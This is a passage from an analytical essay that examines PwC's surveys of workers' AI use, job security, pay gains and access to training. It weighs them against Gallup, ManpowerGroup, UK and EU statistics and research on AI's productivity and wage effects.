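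Whether the engine room is a majority depends on where PwC drew the lines between groups. If PwC had counted everyone who used AI in the past year as far along, the engine room could have included at most the 36% who had not used it. If PwC had split the sample in half on each dimension, the engine room could have been at most 50%. If it had counted only daily users of generative AI as far along and left the scarcity line where it was, the engine room would have been at least 53%. All three choices are defensible. PwC may have had good reasons for its own choice, but it should make them public if its headline is about "the majority".

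Another difficulty is that scarcity is relative. If everyone learned a skill, it would stop being scarce, so most workers will always lack scarce skills, however much their employers train them. Training can move people from the engine room to the AI insurgents, but it can't make them all front-runners. Scarcity is also a poor guide to risk. A bus driver's risk depends on whether demand for bus drivers is falling, which PwC's two dimensions don't measure, and she isn't at risk just because many other people can drive a bus.

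Many workers who don't use AI also feel prepared for change. In the Irish edition of the survey, 73% of workers feel ready to adapt to new ways of working, although only 51% had used AI at work in the past year. Even if everyone who didn't feel ready was among the 49% who hadn't used AI, another 22 workers in every 100 hadn't used it but still felt ready. So at least 45% of the Irish workers who hadn't used AI at work in the past year think they could adapt. By the same calculation, at least a third of them understand which skills they will need in future. They may be too optimistic, since people who have never used a tool at work can easily underestimate how much there is to learn.

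Emmanuelle Vaast, dean of the management faculty at McGill University in Montreal, told Canadian HR Reporter that some employees are actively resistant to AI rather than just behind. She also said that an entry-level employee does not need the same AI skills as a manager. Fiona Ho, who leads human resources at the cybersecurity company Sophos, considers it unrealistic to expect every employee to reach the same level. More courses would do little for people who have decided against using AI, though their refusal could still harm their careers if employers come to expect employees to use it.

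Nearly a quarter of workers who had not used generative AI at work in 2024 said their employer had not given them access to it. Such a worker could be in the engine room because their employer had not bought the software, and could leave it within months once the employer did. The workers most clearly at risk are the 34% of all workers who are in the engine room and say they lack the resources to learn. That share is still alarming, but it is well short of PwC's majority.

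## What daily AI users report, and how far AI use explains it

In the 2026 survey, 68% of workers who used generative AI daily were confident about their job security, compared with 57% of infrequent users. The Jamaica Gleaner reports that daily users were also more likely to trust senior management, to feel confident about learning new skills and to seek promotion, but gives no percentages. PwC's summary calls daily users "significantly more likely" to trust management and feel secure, but in a survey this large, even a small difference can be statistically significant. About 10,900 respondents (22% of 49,364) used generative AI daily. If a similar number used it infrequently, a gap of only 1.4 percentage points would exceed the margin of error. The 11-point gap in job security is therefore too large to be due to chance, but the other gaps could be almost any size.

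The 2025 edition produced larger gaps, on questions about what AI had done for the respondent.

| Workers who reported a gain from AI in | Daily users | Infrequent users | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| productivity | 92% | 58% | 34 points |
| job security | 58% | 36% | 22 points |
| salary | 52% | 32% | 20 points |

In the 2025 press release, Pete Brown said that employees who use AI daily are "reaping the rewards", which assumes that their AI use produced the gains. PwC's figures are consistent with that, but also with AI mostly attracting people who were already doing well.

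### What the questions measure

PwC asked different questions about job security in 2025 and 2026. The 2025 survey asked how far AI had increased or decreased aspects of the respondent's job over the past 12 months, according to *Employees who use GenAI the most see the biggest impact*, an article in PwC's magazine strategy+business. The 2026 figure measures confidence in job security, whatever the reason for it. A teacher with a permanent post who plans lessons with a chatbot could truthfully say that her job is secure and that AI hasn't made it more secure. She would count towards the 68% in 2026 but not the 58% in 2025. The two surveys therefore don't show that daily users became more secure, or that their lead over infrequent users halved from 22 points to 11.

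Workers answering the 2025 question also have to estimate an effect they can't observe. To know whether AI raised her pay, a worker would have to know what she would have earned without it. Workers find it hard to judge even their own speed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 16 programmers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. Afterwards they believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with it. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown is probably out of date, but the misjudgement is still a reason for caution about the 92%.

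The salary figures look too high compared with another result from the same survey. Daily users were 14% of workers in 2025, so the 52% of them who reported a salary gain from AI make up about 7% of all workers. Other AI users were 40% of workers. If 32% of them also reported a gain, that adds 13%, and about a fifth of all workers would have had a salary gain from AI. But only 43% of workers had a pay rise of any kind that year, according to PwC, so AI would have contributed to nearly half of all pay rises. This is hard to reconcile with what employers report. Only 8% of chief executives said AI had brought more than a slight increase in revenue over the past year, according to PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026). Some workers may have moved to a better-paid job and not counted it as a pay rise. Others may have had a good year and given AI some of the credit.

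PwC's choice of comparison also makes the gaps look wider. It compares daily users with infrequent users and leaves out the people in between, who might use AI once or twice a week. According to PwC's full report for 2025, about three-quarters of all AI users saw a gain in productivity. Since 92% of daily users did, the figure for all other users must have been about 69%, well above the 58% for infrequent users. Daily users therefore led all other users by about 23 points, compared with their 34-point lead over infrequent users.

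The 92% is also high because people who find that AI slows them down tend to stop using it, unless their employer insists, and so drop out of the group of daily users. Daily users may be right that AI helps them, but their answers are weak evidence of what would happen if everyone else used it every day.

### Who becomes a daily user

A selection effect is a difference between groups that comes from who joins them rather than what they do. In 2025, 19% of office employees and 5% of manual workers used generative AI daily. If office employees feel more secure than manual workers for reasons unrelated to AI, daily users will feel more secure on average than other workers, because a larger share of them work in offices.

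Suppose a survey covers 2,000 office employees and 2,000 manual workers, and 65% of the office employees and 50% of the manual workers are confident about their jobs, whether or not they use AI. These confidence rates are invented, but the rates of daily use come from PwC.

| | Daily users | Confident daily users | Other workers | Confident other workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 380 | 247 | 1,620 | 1,053 |
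| Manual | 100 | 50 | 1,900 | 950 |
| Total | 480 | 297 (62%) | 3,520 | 2,003 (57%) |

In the example, daily users are 5 points more confident than other workers, although AI has no effect on anyone. The gap arises because office employees are 15 points more confident than manual workers and make up 79% of daily users but 46% of other workers. Multiplying the 33-point difference in share by the 15-point difference in confidence (0.33 × 15) gives about 5 points.

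The same multiplication shows that type of work can't explain PwC's 11-point gap by itself. Office employees would have to be 33 points more confident than manual workers, which seems too large a difference. PwC also compares daily users with infrequent users, who have some use for AI and so probably include more office employees than the "other workers" in the example. Type of work would then explain less than 5 points of the gap.

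But daily users differ from other workers in more than one way, and seniority probably matters more than type of work for some of the results. In 2025, 72% of senior executives were strongly optimistic about the future of their roles, compared with 43% of non-managers, according to PwC. That 29-point gap is wider than the 18-point gap PwC reports on the same subject between daily users (69%) and infrequent users (51%). The figure for non-users was 44%.

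A rough calculation suggests that seniority accounts for about a third of the gap in optimism between daily AI users and other workers. It assumes a group of 1,000 workers, made up of 550 non-managers, 300 managers and 150 senior executives, which fits PwC's averages for 2025. At the 2024 rates of daily use, 39 of the non-managers, 51 of the managers and 30 of the executives would use AI daily. If optimism depended only on rank, about 58% of these daily users would be optimistic, compared with 52% of everyone else, a gap of 6 points. The actual gap in 2025 was about 19 points. The calculation gives only an order of magnitude, because it combines figures from two years and the mix of ranks is a guess.

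Trust in senior management is even more closely tied to rank, since senior employees are part of management or work alongside it. Edelman found that 79% of executives say management always tells employees the truth, compared with 46% of associates (entry-level employees and others who manage nobody). Executives are more common among daily users than among other groups, so daily users would trust management more even if AI had no effect on trust.

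Sector could add to the difference, as PwC found more optimism in technology and banking than in retail. A respondent's country also has a very large effect on the answers. In Indonesia, 63% of infrequent users said in 2025 that AI had improved their job security, compared with 58% of daily users worldwide. AI may have done more for Indonesians, or they may answer surveys more favourably in general.

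But most of PwC's gaps also appear within Indonesia, so differences between countries don't seem to be their main source. PwC reports that daily users there led infrequent users by 19 points on job security (82% against 63%) and by 20 points on salary (72% against 52%), close to the global gaps of 22 and 20. The productivity lead was smaller, at 21 points against 34 worldwide, partly because 96% of Indonesian daily users reported a gain, which left little room for a larger lead. Daily users were 16% of the Indonesian sample of 812, or about 130 people, so the margin of error on their answers is around 7 points.

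PwC could remove much of this doubt with data it already has. For its 2025 analysis of motivation, it compared workers after "statistically matching" them on factors such as gender, age and geography. Matching compares workers who share the same characteristics, for example a woman in her thirties who uses AI daily at a German bank with women of the same age at German banks who use it infrequently. PwC describes this method only for motivation, not for its comparison of daily and infrequent users. With about 7,000 daily users in 2025 and nearly 11,000 in 2026, it has enough respondents to match on rank, sector and type of work as well. Matching would not remove differences that the survey doesn't measure, such as talent, but a gap that remained after matching would be much more convincing.

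### When confidence comes before AI use

Even among people in identical jobs, confidence may lead to AI use instead of resulting from it. This reverse causation is plausible for everything PwC compared in 2026. An employee who isn't worried about losing her job is freer to spend an afternoon finding out what a chatbot is useful for. Someone who wants a promotion has a reason to learn a tool that senior managers are enthusiastic about. People who pick up new skills easily will find AI less daunting, and those who trust management are more likely to believe its assurances that they won't lose their jobs to AI.

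Workers' sense of job security could also affect how much they use AI. A worker who fears that AI will replace her may start using it every day to make herself harder to replace. Daily users would then include some unusually anxious people, and the 11-point gap would understate how much AI use raises confidence. The 2025 results contain a hint of this, since 70% of daily users expected technology to have a major impact on their jobs over the next three years, compared with fewer than half of all workers. But people who expect a major impact don't necessarily fear it, and daily users were also the most optimistic group.

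Good management could increase both AI use and trust. Edelman asked employees who had been through a major change at work, most often the introduction of AI, how it had gone. Among those with a positive overall experience, 82% trusted their chief executive, compared with 49% of those with a negative one. Many in the positive group said that guidance, time to plan and chances to build skills had helped. An employer that provides these when introducing AI will probably have more daily users and more trust. AI use and trust would then be correlated in PwC's data even if neither caused the other.

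PwC surveys different people each year, so its results can't show whether workers became more confident after they started using AI or were already confident. The best evidence on this has to come from other sources.

### Studies that isolate the effect of AI

The most informative studies compare workers who got AI with similar workers who didn't, and measure their output or pay directly. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a business software company. The company gave some agents earlier access to an AI assistant that read each customer chat and suggested replies, which the agents could use or ignore.

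Because agents got the assistant at different times, the researchers could compare how each agent's output changed after it arrived with the change over the same months among agents who didn't have it yet. If the agents with early access had always been more skilled or more ambitious, that difference would exist both before and after the assistant arrived, so it would cancel out. The method could still go wrong if managers had given the assistant first to teams that were about to improve anyway.

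Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more customer problems per hour. The least experienced and least skilled agents improved most, by roughly a third, while the best and most experienced got little faster and the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it. The researchers think the AI learned the best agents' habits from past chats and helped beginners adopt them, which would explain why the best agents had little to gain.

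This narrows differences within a job. Suppose a beginner resolves 2 problems an hour and an expert resolves 3, making the expert 50% more productive. If the beginner's output rises by a third, to about 2.7, and the expert's stays the same, the expert's lead falls to about 12%.

The study is good evidence that AI can make workers more productive, and therefore that some of the gains in PwC's surveys are real. But it covers one occupation in one company, and the assistant ran on a model that predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Current models can do far more of an expert's work, so experts may gain more now than they did then, and it is unclear whether beginners still gain the most.

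Higher output doesn't automatically mean higher pay. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) tested this in Denmark in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. They asked about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are useful, including accountants, teachers and software developers, whether and how they used chatbots. They then linked the answers to government records of the workers' earnings and hours. The records go back to before ChatGPT, so the researchers could compare how the pay of users and non-users changed before and after chatbots arrived.

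Users said chatbots saved them about 3% of their working time, yet the records showed no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations. The estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than about 1%, or about €400 a year for someone who earns €40,000. In PwC's 2025 survey, by contrast, more than half of daily users said AI had increased their salary.

Several things could reconcile the two findings. The Danish surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when chatbots were weaker and fewer people used them every day. Danish wages may also adjust slowly because unions and employers negotiate many of them. PwC's daily users are more committed than the wider group who have tried a chatbot. Still, the simplest explanation is that many of PwC's respondents would have received their pay rise anyway. Humlum and Vestergaard found direct evidence of a selection effect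 on pay in an earlier paper on the same Danish occupations, where ChatGPT users had earned more than non-users even before ChatGPT existed.

Other researchers compare whole occupations by how much of their work AI can do. This avoids the problem that people choose whether to use AI, but other events that affect the same occupations, such as a slump in technology hiring, can distort the results. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) finds that earnings rose in the more exposed occupations and that unemployment hardly changed. The paper also describes two studies with less favourable findings. Using records from ADP, an American payroll company, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 6% between late 2022 and mid-2025, while it grew among older workers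 in the same occupations. Employment fell where AI automates tasks, not where it assists people, and wages changed little. Dominski and Lee associate greater exposure with lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours.

The payroll results matter for PwC's comparison because PwC surveys only people who have jobs. If AI leads a company to hire fewer graduates, the graduates it doesn't hire won't appear in the sample as insecure workers, while its existing employees may use AI every day and feel secure. Daily users' answers could therefore be positive even in an occupation where AI was reducing the number of jobs.

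All of these studies are older than PwC's latest fieldwork, from May and June 2026. The customer-support data come from before ChatGPT, the Danish surveys end in 2024 and the payroll records end in mid-2025. AI may affect pay more now than it did in Denmark in 2024. Earlier findings of no effect on pay don't rule that out, but PwC's self-reports aren't enough to establish it.

### The pay premium for AI skills

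PwC's second source on pay, the AI Jobs Barometer, draws on more than one billion job advertisements in 27 countries and territories instead of workers' answers. PwC's press release of 15 June, *AI reshapes global labour market into two distinct paths, rewarding human skills* (2026), puts the average wage premium for AI skills at 62%, up from 57% a year earlier. The premium ranges from 16% in government to 118% in consumer markets, with health at 37% and technology, media and telecommunications at 84%.

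Job advertisements record what employers ask for and offer to pay at the time. Unlike survey answers, they don't depend on anyone's memory or self-confidence. They are therefore good evidence that demand for AI skills is growing. Postings that require such skills grew by 69%, compared with 9% for all jobs. But an advertisement doesn't show whether the employer filled the job, what the new employee earned or whether she used the AI skills it listed. Many employers also leave the salary out or promote someone without advertising.

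How PwC calculates the premium matters even more. The Barometer says it compares salaries for jobs that require AI skills with salaries for "comparable roles" that don't. But the note to its chart describes a looser method, in which PwC splits each sector's job advertisements into AI and non-AI jobs and compares the two groups' pay. If PwC makes no further adjustment, then in consumer markets it is comparing the pay of, say, a machine-learning engineer at a supermarket's head office with that of everyone else the supermarket hires, including shelf stackers.

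A premium calculated this way can be large even if AI skills add nothing to anyone's pay. Suppose a retailer pays every data analyst €60,000 and every shop assistant €25,000, and asks for AI skills only in some of its advertisements for analysts. The average salary in those advertisements is €60,000. If the other advertisements are for 10 analysts and 90 shop assistants, their average is €28,500. The premium is then about 110%, although analysts earn the same with or without AI skills. This effect may help explain why PwC finds the highest premium in consumer markets, where many jobs pay little.

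The advertisements also cover different workers from the survey's daily users. The Barometer counts an advertisement as an AI job if it requires at least one AI-related skill, and it describes the workers in these jobs as specialists with advanced skills such as machine learning. Such jobs made up 11.4% of advertisements in technology, media and telecommunications in 2025 and less than 1% in health. Daily users of generative AI made up 22% of all workers in 2026. Most of them must be people like accountants and marketing staff, who use AI in jobs that were not advertised as AI jobs.

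The 62% premium compares one advertised job with another, so it doesn't measure how much more a worker earns by using AI in her present job. To get the premium, she would normally have to qualify for the better-paid job and move to it. An accountant who starts to use a chatbot every day has no reason to expect her salary to rise by 62%, or even by 6%. The Danish estimate of at most 1% is a much better guide to what she could gain, though it is older and covers only one country.

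### Differences within jobs and between them

The customer-support study suggests that AI narrows differences between people who do the same job, at least in output. PwC's survey suggests that AI widens differences between jobs, because a far larger share of office employees than manual workers use it daily. Both could be true. If daily use raised a worker's output by 15% in any job and less frequent use had no effect, then at the 2025 rates of use, average output would rise by 2.9% among office employees (19% of 15%) and by 0.8% among manual workers (5% of 15%). The gap between the two groups would widen by about 2 percentage points, even if beginners in every office caught up with their senior colleagues.

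Whether AI narrows differences in output within a job depends on who uses it. In the customer-support study, the company gave the tool to beginners along with everyone else. Where workers decide for themselves, the better paid may start first, as in Denmark, and the beginners it would help most may go without it. Narrower differences in output also may not lead to narrower differences in pay. If employers respond by hiring fewer beginners, as the American payroll records suggest for occupations exposed to AI, the gap narrows only among those who get hired.

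The evidence that AI widens pay differences between jobs is mixed. The Barometer calls jobs "professionalised" if AI takes over the easier tasks and leaves the more expert ones to people, as with recruiters, and "democratised" if AI takes over the expert tasks, as with loan officers. Between 2021 and 2025, average advertised salaries rose by 37% in professionalised jobs and 26% in democratised ones, in the six countries with long enough data. PwC describes this as 42% faster growth (37 divided by 26), but pay in professionalised jobs rose by about 9% relative to pay in democratised jobs (1.37 divided by 1.26). Some of that relative rise happened before ChatGPT was released, and other causes could have contributed to the rest.

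The Barometer's classification also suggests that pay will not necessarily rise fastest in the jobs that use AI most. Its list of democratised jobs includes software developers and finance managers, both office jobs in which AI can do a good deal of the work. Many people in these jobs probably use AI every day, yet the jobs are not in the group with faster pay growth. A manual worker who never uses a chatbot may face less of this kind of pressure on pay than an office worker who uses one all day.

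There is therefore good evidence that an early model narrowed the gaps in output between customer-support agents, and similar narrowing within other jobs is plausible. AI adoption clearly differs between jobs, but nobody has yet shown that this has made pay more unequal. PwC could test part of the idea by publishing the gap between daily and infrequent users separately for office and manual workers, and for junior and senior staff. If most of the 11-point gap disappeared within those groups, daily users' advantage would come mainly from the jobs they already had.

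## What other surveys and official statistics show about training

PwC measures access to training by asking workers whether they have the resources they need. Other organisations measure how many people took part in any training, how long it lasted or what it cost, and a few ask about training in AI. These measures can move in opposite directions. For example, a company with 100 employees might replace a two-day course that half of them took each year with a one-hour online lesson on AI for everyone. The share of employees who get any training would double to 100%, and the share trained in AI would rise from zero to 100%. Total training time would fall from 800 hours to 100, assuming eight-hour days, and spending would probably fall too. The share of employees who say they have the resources they need could rise or fall, depending on how much they valued the old course.

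A rise in participation would therefore not disprove PwC's 8-point fall in access, and a cut in spending would not prove it.

### Perceived access in other surveys

ManpowerGroup's *Global Talent Barometer* (2026) includes the question closest to PwC's. The staffing company surveyed 13,918 workers in 19 countries between 1 September and 1 October 2025. It asked them to rate, on a 10-point scale, whether they had enough opportunities with their current employer to gain the skills and experience they need for their career goals. In the 2026 edition, 76% said they did, compared with 77% in the 2025 edition and 73% in the one before.

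That is much higher than PwC's 59%, although ManpowerGroup began its survey only two weeks after PwC finished its 2025 fieldwork. ManpowerGroup asks about opportunities rather than resources, covers fewer countries and gives each of them equal weight. It may also count a milder answer as a yes. The main problem is that ManpowerGroup's series ends just before the fall in PwC's figures begins. Until then, workers' view of their opportunities seems to have been steady or slightly improving. If ManpowerGroup surveys workers every September, its next edition will be a much better test of whether that view has worsened.

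The UK results are a little weaker. In ManpowerGroup's survey of 1,018 British workers, the same measure fell 4 points to 75%. With samples of that size, chance alone could produce a change of about 3.7 points, so this is limited evidence of a decline.

ManpowerGroup's figures also show how much a question's wording matters. The share of workers confident about using the latest technology fell from 78% to 64% in a year, after the company rewrote the question to mention AI. ManpowerGroup attributes the 14-point drop to the new wording. The drop is nearly twice the fall in PwC's access figure.

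In the United States, the polling firm Gallup (2026) found in August that 31% of employees reported opportunities to learn and grow at work in the past year. This is probably the share who strongly agreed, a stricter test than PwC's, which would help explain why it is 20 points lower. Among Generation Z and younger millennials, the share reporting such opportunities fell from 48% in 2020 to 37% in 2025. It also fell by 11 points among older millennials. Gallup's figures moved in the same direction as PwC's, but over five years, in one country and only up to 2025.

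Ipsos' *The Workplace Reality* (2026), a survey from after PwC's fieldwork, reported in October on 9,100 employees in 32 countries. Career support was the factor most consistently linked to whether they wanted to stay with their employer. Career support is broader than training, since it can also include promotion or a helpful manager, and the published findings contain no earlier figure for comparison.

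### How many people get any training

Official statistics on participation in training mostly show small increases. The UK Department for Education's *Employer Skills Survey* asks employers what training they provided, so it doesn't rely on workers' judgement of what they need. Interviewers telephoned 22,712 employers for the 2024 edition between June 2024 and January 2025. These employers had trained 63% of their staff in the previous 12 months, up from 60% in 2022.

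Yet the share of employers that had provided any training fell from 66% in 2017 to 60% in 2022 and 59% in 2024. More staff can get training from fewer employers if large employers expand theirs. Workplaces with 100 or more employees provided 18% more training days in 2024 than in 2022, while those with 5 to 24 employees provided 15% fewer. Changes also varied sharply by sector. The share of staff who received training fell from 75% to 55% in public administration and rose from 50% to 62% in transport and storage. Workers in these two sectors could therefore have given PwC opposite but accurate answers while participation rose overall.

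Participation also requires only one short course. Among employers that trained anyone, 74% provided health and safety training, up from 71%. A warehouse worker whose only training was a fire-safety briefing counts toward the 63%, but she may still feel that she lacks the resources to learn what she needs.

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, publishes two rates of adult participation in education and training. The first covers the past 12 months and was 28.1% among adults aged 25 to 64 in 2024, up 3.1 points from 2022, according to Romania Insider's *Romania ranks low among EU countries by lifelong learning rate* (2026). The second covers the past four weeks and reached a record 13.7% in 2025, according to Trading Economics' *Adult Participation In Learning* (2026). Eurostat considers the 12-month rate the better measure but has it only for every second year, so the four-week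 rate is more current. The four-week rate still fell in 2025 in several countries where participation is relatively high, including Austria, where it went from 17.6% to 16.1%.

Both rates cover adults with and without jobs, so neither is a measure of training at work. Eurostat also counts courses unrelated to work, such as an evening pottery class, and leaves out guided on-the-job training, such as a colleague teaching an accountant to check a chatbot's figures. In Ireland, the number of adult learners fell slightly between the last quarters of 2024 and 2025, but SLMRU's *Lifelong Learning Amongst Adults in Ireland* reports 11,700 more people in job-related courses outside the formal education system.

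Training rates from different surveys are especially hard to compare. Eurostat's 12-month rate for 2022, from the EU's Labour Force Survey, was 25% (28.1% minus 3.1 points). The EU's Adult Education Survey put participation that year at about four in ten, according to Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training. The two figures differ by about 15 points, although they measure nearly the same thing and both exclude guided on-the-job training. Only changes within one survey are worth comparing with the fall in PwC's survey.

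In September 2025, 44% of workers surveyed by ManpowerGroup in 19 countries said they had completed training in the past six months, the same share as a year earlier.

### Time and money

Training in the UK has become shorter and cheaper even though more people get it.

| UK employers' training | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of staff trained | 60% | 63% |
| Days per person trained | 6.0 | 5.7 |
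| Days per employee | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Spending per employee, in 2024 prices | £1,960 | £1,700 |

Training per employee stayed at 3.6 days between 2022 and 2024, as the share of employees trained rose from 60% to 63% while days per trainee fell from 6.0 to 5.7. Spending per employee fell by 13%, entirely because each day of training cost less. Dividing total spending by total days gives about £550 a day in 2022 and £480 in 2024. The spending figures come from a follow-up survey of 5,935 of the employers.

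Cheaper training is not necessarily worse. According to the Career Development Institute's *Economic growth hit by declining employer investment in training*, cheaper online courses may explain some of the decline in investment. That fits the Department for Education's finding that 70% of employers who train staff used online courses in 2024, compared with 51% in 2017. The Brussels Times' *EU online learning surges by two-thirds in six years* reports that 34.8% of the EU's internet users learned online in 2025, though not necessarily for work, up from 33.4% in 2024 and 21.4% in 2019. An online course costs less because an employer can give the same one to thousands of people. But it may suit their jobs less well than a course with a teacher, so workers could reasonably say they lack what they need even if their employer records as many training days as before.

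*Understanding employer investment in skills* (2026), by the British research organisation Learning and Work Institute, finds that UK employers invested 29% less in training per employee in 2024 than in 2011, while average training time per trainee fell from 7.8 days to 5.7. The decline began long before offices used chatbots, so AI can't have started it. It also continued through years when the share of staff trained barely changed, which is why that measure alone doesn't show it.

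Employers, however, report fewer skills problems than before. In 2024 they judged 4.0% of their staff to be less than fully proficient, down from 5.7% in 2022 and the lowest share since the UK-wide series began in 2011. In ManpowerGroup's survey, 89% of workers believed they had the skills and experience to do their present jobs. These results are compatible with PwC's finding if the workers who say they lack resources are thinking about the job they will have in three years. An employer that looks only at today's work could cut the training budget, see no loss of proficiency and still leave its staff feeling unprepared for future work.

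### Training in AI

Data on AI training are much scarcer. The closest these sources come to a trend is the UK survey's question about training in new technology. Among employers that trained staff, 50% provided it in 2024, up from 46% in 2022. The share of employers that trained any staff fell from 60% to 59%, so the rise across all employers was smaller, from about 28% to about 30%. New technology includes much besides AI, such as a new till system, and employers that trained one person count the same as those that trained everyone.

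Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* reports that only half of employees in advanced economies say their organisation offers training in responsible AI. This figure relates much more directly to AI skills, but it is a single measurement. It also doesn't show how many employees have taken the training, and a course on responsible use may consist mainly of rules about confidential data. In the same study, half of employees felt they would be left behind if they didn't use AI.

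ManpowerGroup's figures allow an indirect comparison. Regular AI use at work rose from about 40% of workers to 45%, which ManpowerGroup reports as a 13% increase because it gives changes in relative terms. The share who had recently received training of any kind stayed at 44%. This resembles PwC's pattern, a year earlier and on a smaller scale. But training could have shifted towards AI without changing the total.

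### Junior staff and executives

Several surveys find that senior people report more opportunities to gain skills. In ManpowerGroup's survey, 88% of executives and senior staff said they had enough of these opportunities, compared with 65% of essential front-line workers. That 23-point gap is close to the 21-point gap between senior executives and non-managers in PwC's 2025 data, although the two companies define the ranks differently.

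Edelman (2026) surveyed more than 10,000 employees in ten markets for *Trust at Work* and found an even wider gap in how people experience change. Among those who had been through at least one major transformation at work in the past year, 49% of associates (non-managers) did not call the experience positive overall, compared with 26% of mid-level employees and 17% of executives. Executives often decide on these changes, so it isn't surprising that they like them more. They were also more likely to say that management communicates regularly about the organisation (78%, compared with 55% of associates).

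Training may explain some of the gap, but Edelman's questions don't separate it from other causes. Among employees with a good experience of change, 67% credited being able to adapt on their own terms, but they may have meant training or only the guidance and time to plan.

The survey's question about losing one's job has the same weakness. The 77% of employees who worry about this gave causes such as automation, offshoring, insufficient training or tariffs. New worries about tariffs alone could account for the 4-point rise that Edelman reports, so the rise isn't evidence that more workers feel undertrained.

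### How many people use AI at work

AI use is easier to check, because Gallup asks American employees about it every quarter. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that 21% used AI at work at least occasionally in 2023, when Gallup first asked. The table's 2025 figures come from The HR Digest's *Gallup Explores Workplace AI Use* (2026). Its 2026 figures come, in order, from Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (2026), Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) and Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

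| US employees who use AI at work | A few times a year or more | A few times a week or more | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | – | – | 10% |
| October to December 2025 | 46% | 26% | 12% |
| January to March 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| April to June 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% |
| August 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% |

PwC found higher AI use than Gallup did in the same quarter. In PwC's survey, 64% of workers had used AI and 22% used generative AI daily, while Gallup's corresponding figures were 52% and 15%.

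Question wording explains part of the 12-point gap in overall use. PwC counts anyone who used AI at work in the past 12 months, even once. Gallup asks how often people use it. The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026) lists "once a year" and "less than once a year" among the possible answers, and Gallup doesn't count people who chose either one as users. But few people can have chosen them, because at the end of 2025, 46% were users by Gallup's definition and nearly half never used AI, which leaves around 5% in between.

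PwC's figure for daily use is 7 points higher than Gallup's, even though PwC asks only about generative AI and Gallup asks about any AI. The gap must therefore come from who answered. Part of it is probably geography, since PwC surveys many countries where enthusiasm for AI is high. ManpowerGroup found regular use at 77% in India, against an average of 45% for its 19 countries. PwC's British figures, 56% for any use and 19% for daily use, are closer to Gallup's for the United States.

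The way the two firms find respondents could explain some of the rest. Gallup recruits its panel by random sampling instead of letting volunteers sign up. It weights the answers by age, gender, education, race and region, while PwC describes weighting only by age and gender. The mix of industries matters a lot for AI use, because 44% of Gallup's technology employees use AI daily, compared with between 8% and 17% in seven of its ten industries. If 10 respondents in every 100 worked in technology instead of an industry where 12% use AI daily, the overall share of daily users would rise by about 3 points.

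Gallup and PwC agree much more closely on how fast daily AI use is growing than on how common it is. Between the quarters in which PwC did its two surveys, daily use grew by half in Gallup's data (from 10% to 15%) and by a little more than half in PwC's (from 14% to 22%). PwC may well overstate how many people use AI, but it is right that the number is rising quickly.

### How the evidence compares with PwC's

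| Source | Measure | Direction | Comparability with PwC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ManpowerGroup | Enough opportunities to gain skills, 19 countries | Up from 73% to 77%, then 76% | Closest question, but ends in September 2025 |
| Gallup | Opportunities to learn and grow, younger US employees | Down from 48% in 2020 to 37% in 2025 | Similar idea, but one country and age group |
| ManpowerGroup | Any training in the past six months | Flat at 44% | Participation, not access |
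| Department for Education | Share of UK staff trained | Up from 60% in 2022 to 63% in 2024 | Employers' reports; ends in January 2025 |
| Romania Insider | EU adults in education or training, 12 months | Up from 25% in 2022 to 28.1% in 2024 | Includes people without jobs and courses unrelated to work |
| Department for Education | Real spending per UK employee | Down from £1,960 in 2022 to £1,700 in 2024 | Cost, which can fall without any loss of time |
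| Department for Education | UK training employers that cover new technology | Up from 46% in 2022 to 50% in 2024 | Wider than AI; counts employers, not workers |
| Melbourne Business School | Employer offers training in responsible AI | Half of employees; no trend | AI training, but a single reading |
| Edelman | Worry about losing one's job | Up 4 points since August 2024, to 77% | Can't isolate training |
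| Gallup | Daily AI use by US employees | Up to 16% in August 2026 | Similar growth, lower level |

The sources are most consistent on the growth of AI use and the advantage of senior staff. Their results on training differ mostly because they measure different things. Participation rose in the UK and the EU while UK spending fell, which is possible because an employer can train more people with less time and money. Perceived access to training rose in ManpowerGroup's survey but fell among the younger Americans in Gallup's. This difference is harder to explain, although the surveys' different countries, ages and periods could account for it.

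None of these training series covers the whole period between PwC's two surveys, from summer 2025 to early summer 2026, and none gives a trend for AI training. They therefore neither confirm nor directly contradict PwC's 8-point fall.

In the UK, the share of staff trained stayed between 60% and 63% in every edition of the employer survey from 2013 to 2024. If PwC's result meant that 8 in every 100 workers had stopped getting any training within ten months, the change would be far bigger than any in that series. Opinions about training may shift faster, since ManpowerGroup's figure rose 4 points in a single year. A change in what workers need or expect is therefore more plausible than a sudden collapse in participation, though shorter and cheaper courses may have added to their dissatisfaction. The Department for Education has alternated large and small samples since 2022, so its next survey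 should be a large one. If it again begins in June and asks about the previous 12 months, it will cover most of the period in which PwC's figure fell.

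## Why employers train some workers more than others

In PwC's 2026 survey, 79% of front-runners said they had the learning resources they need, compared with 39% of the engine room. Economists argue that whether employers pay for training or leave it to workers depends mainly on who keeps the extra income that a trained worker produces.

### General and specific training

The American economist Gary Becker worked out the standard theory in *Investment in Human Capital* (1962), which distinguishes general training, which is useful to many employers, from specific training, which raises a worker's productivity more at the firm that provides it. A doctor's training is general because she can use her skills at another hospital. Learning how a company is organised is specific training because the knowledge is worth little elsewhere.

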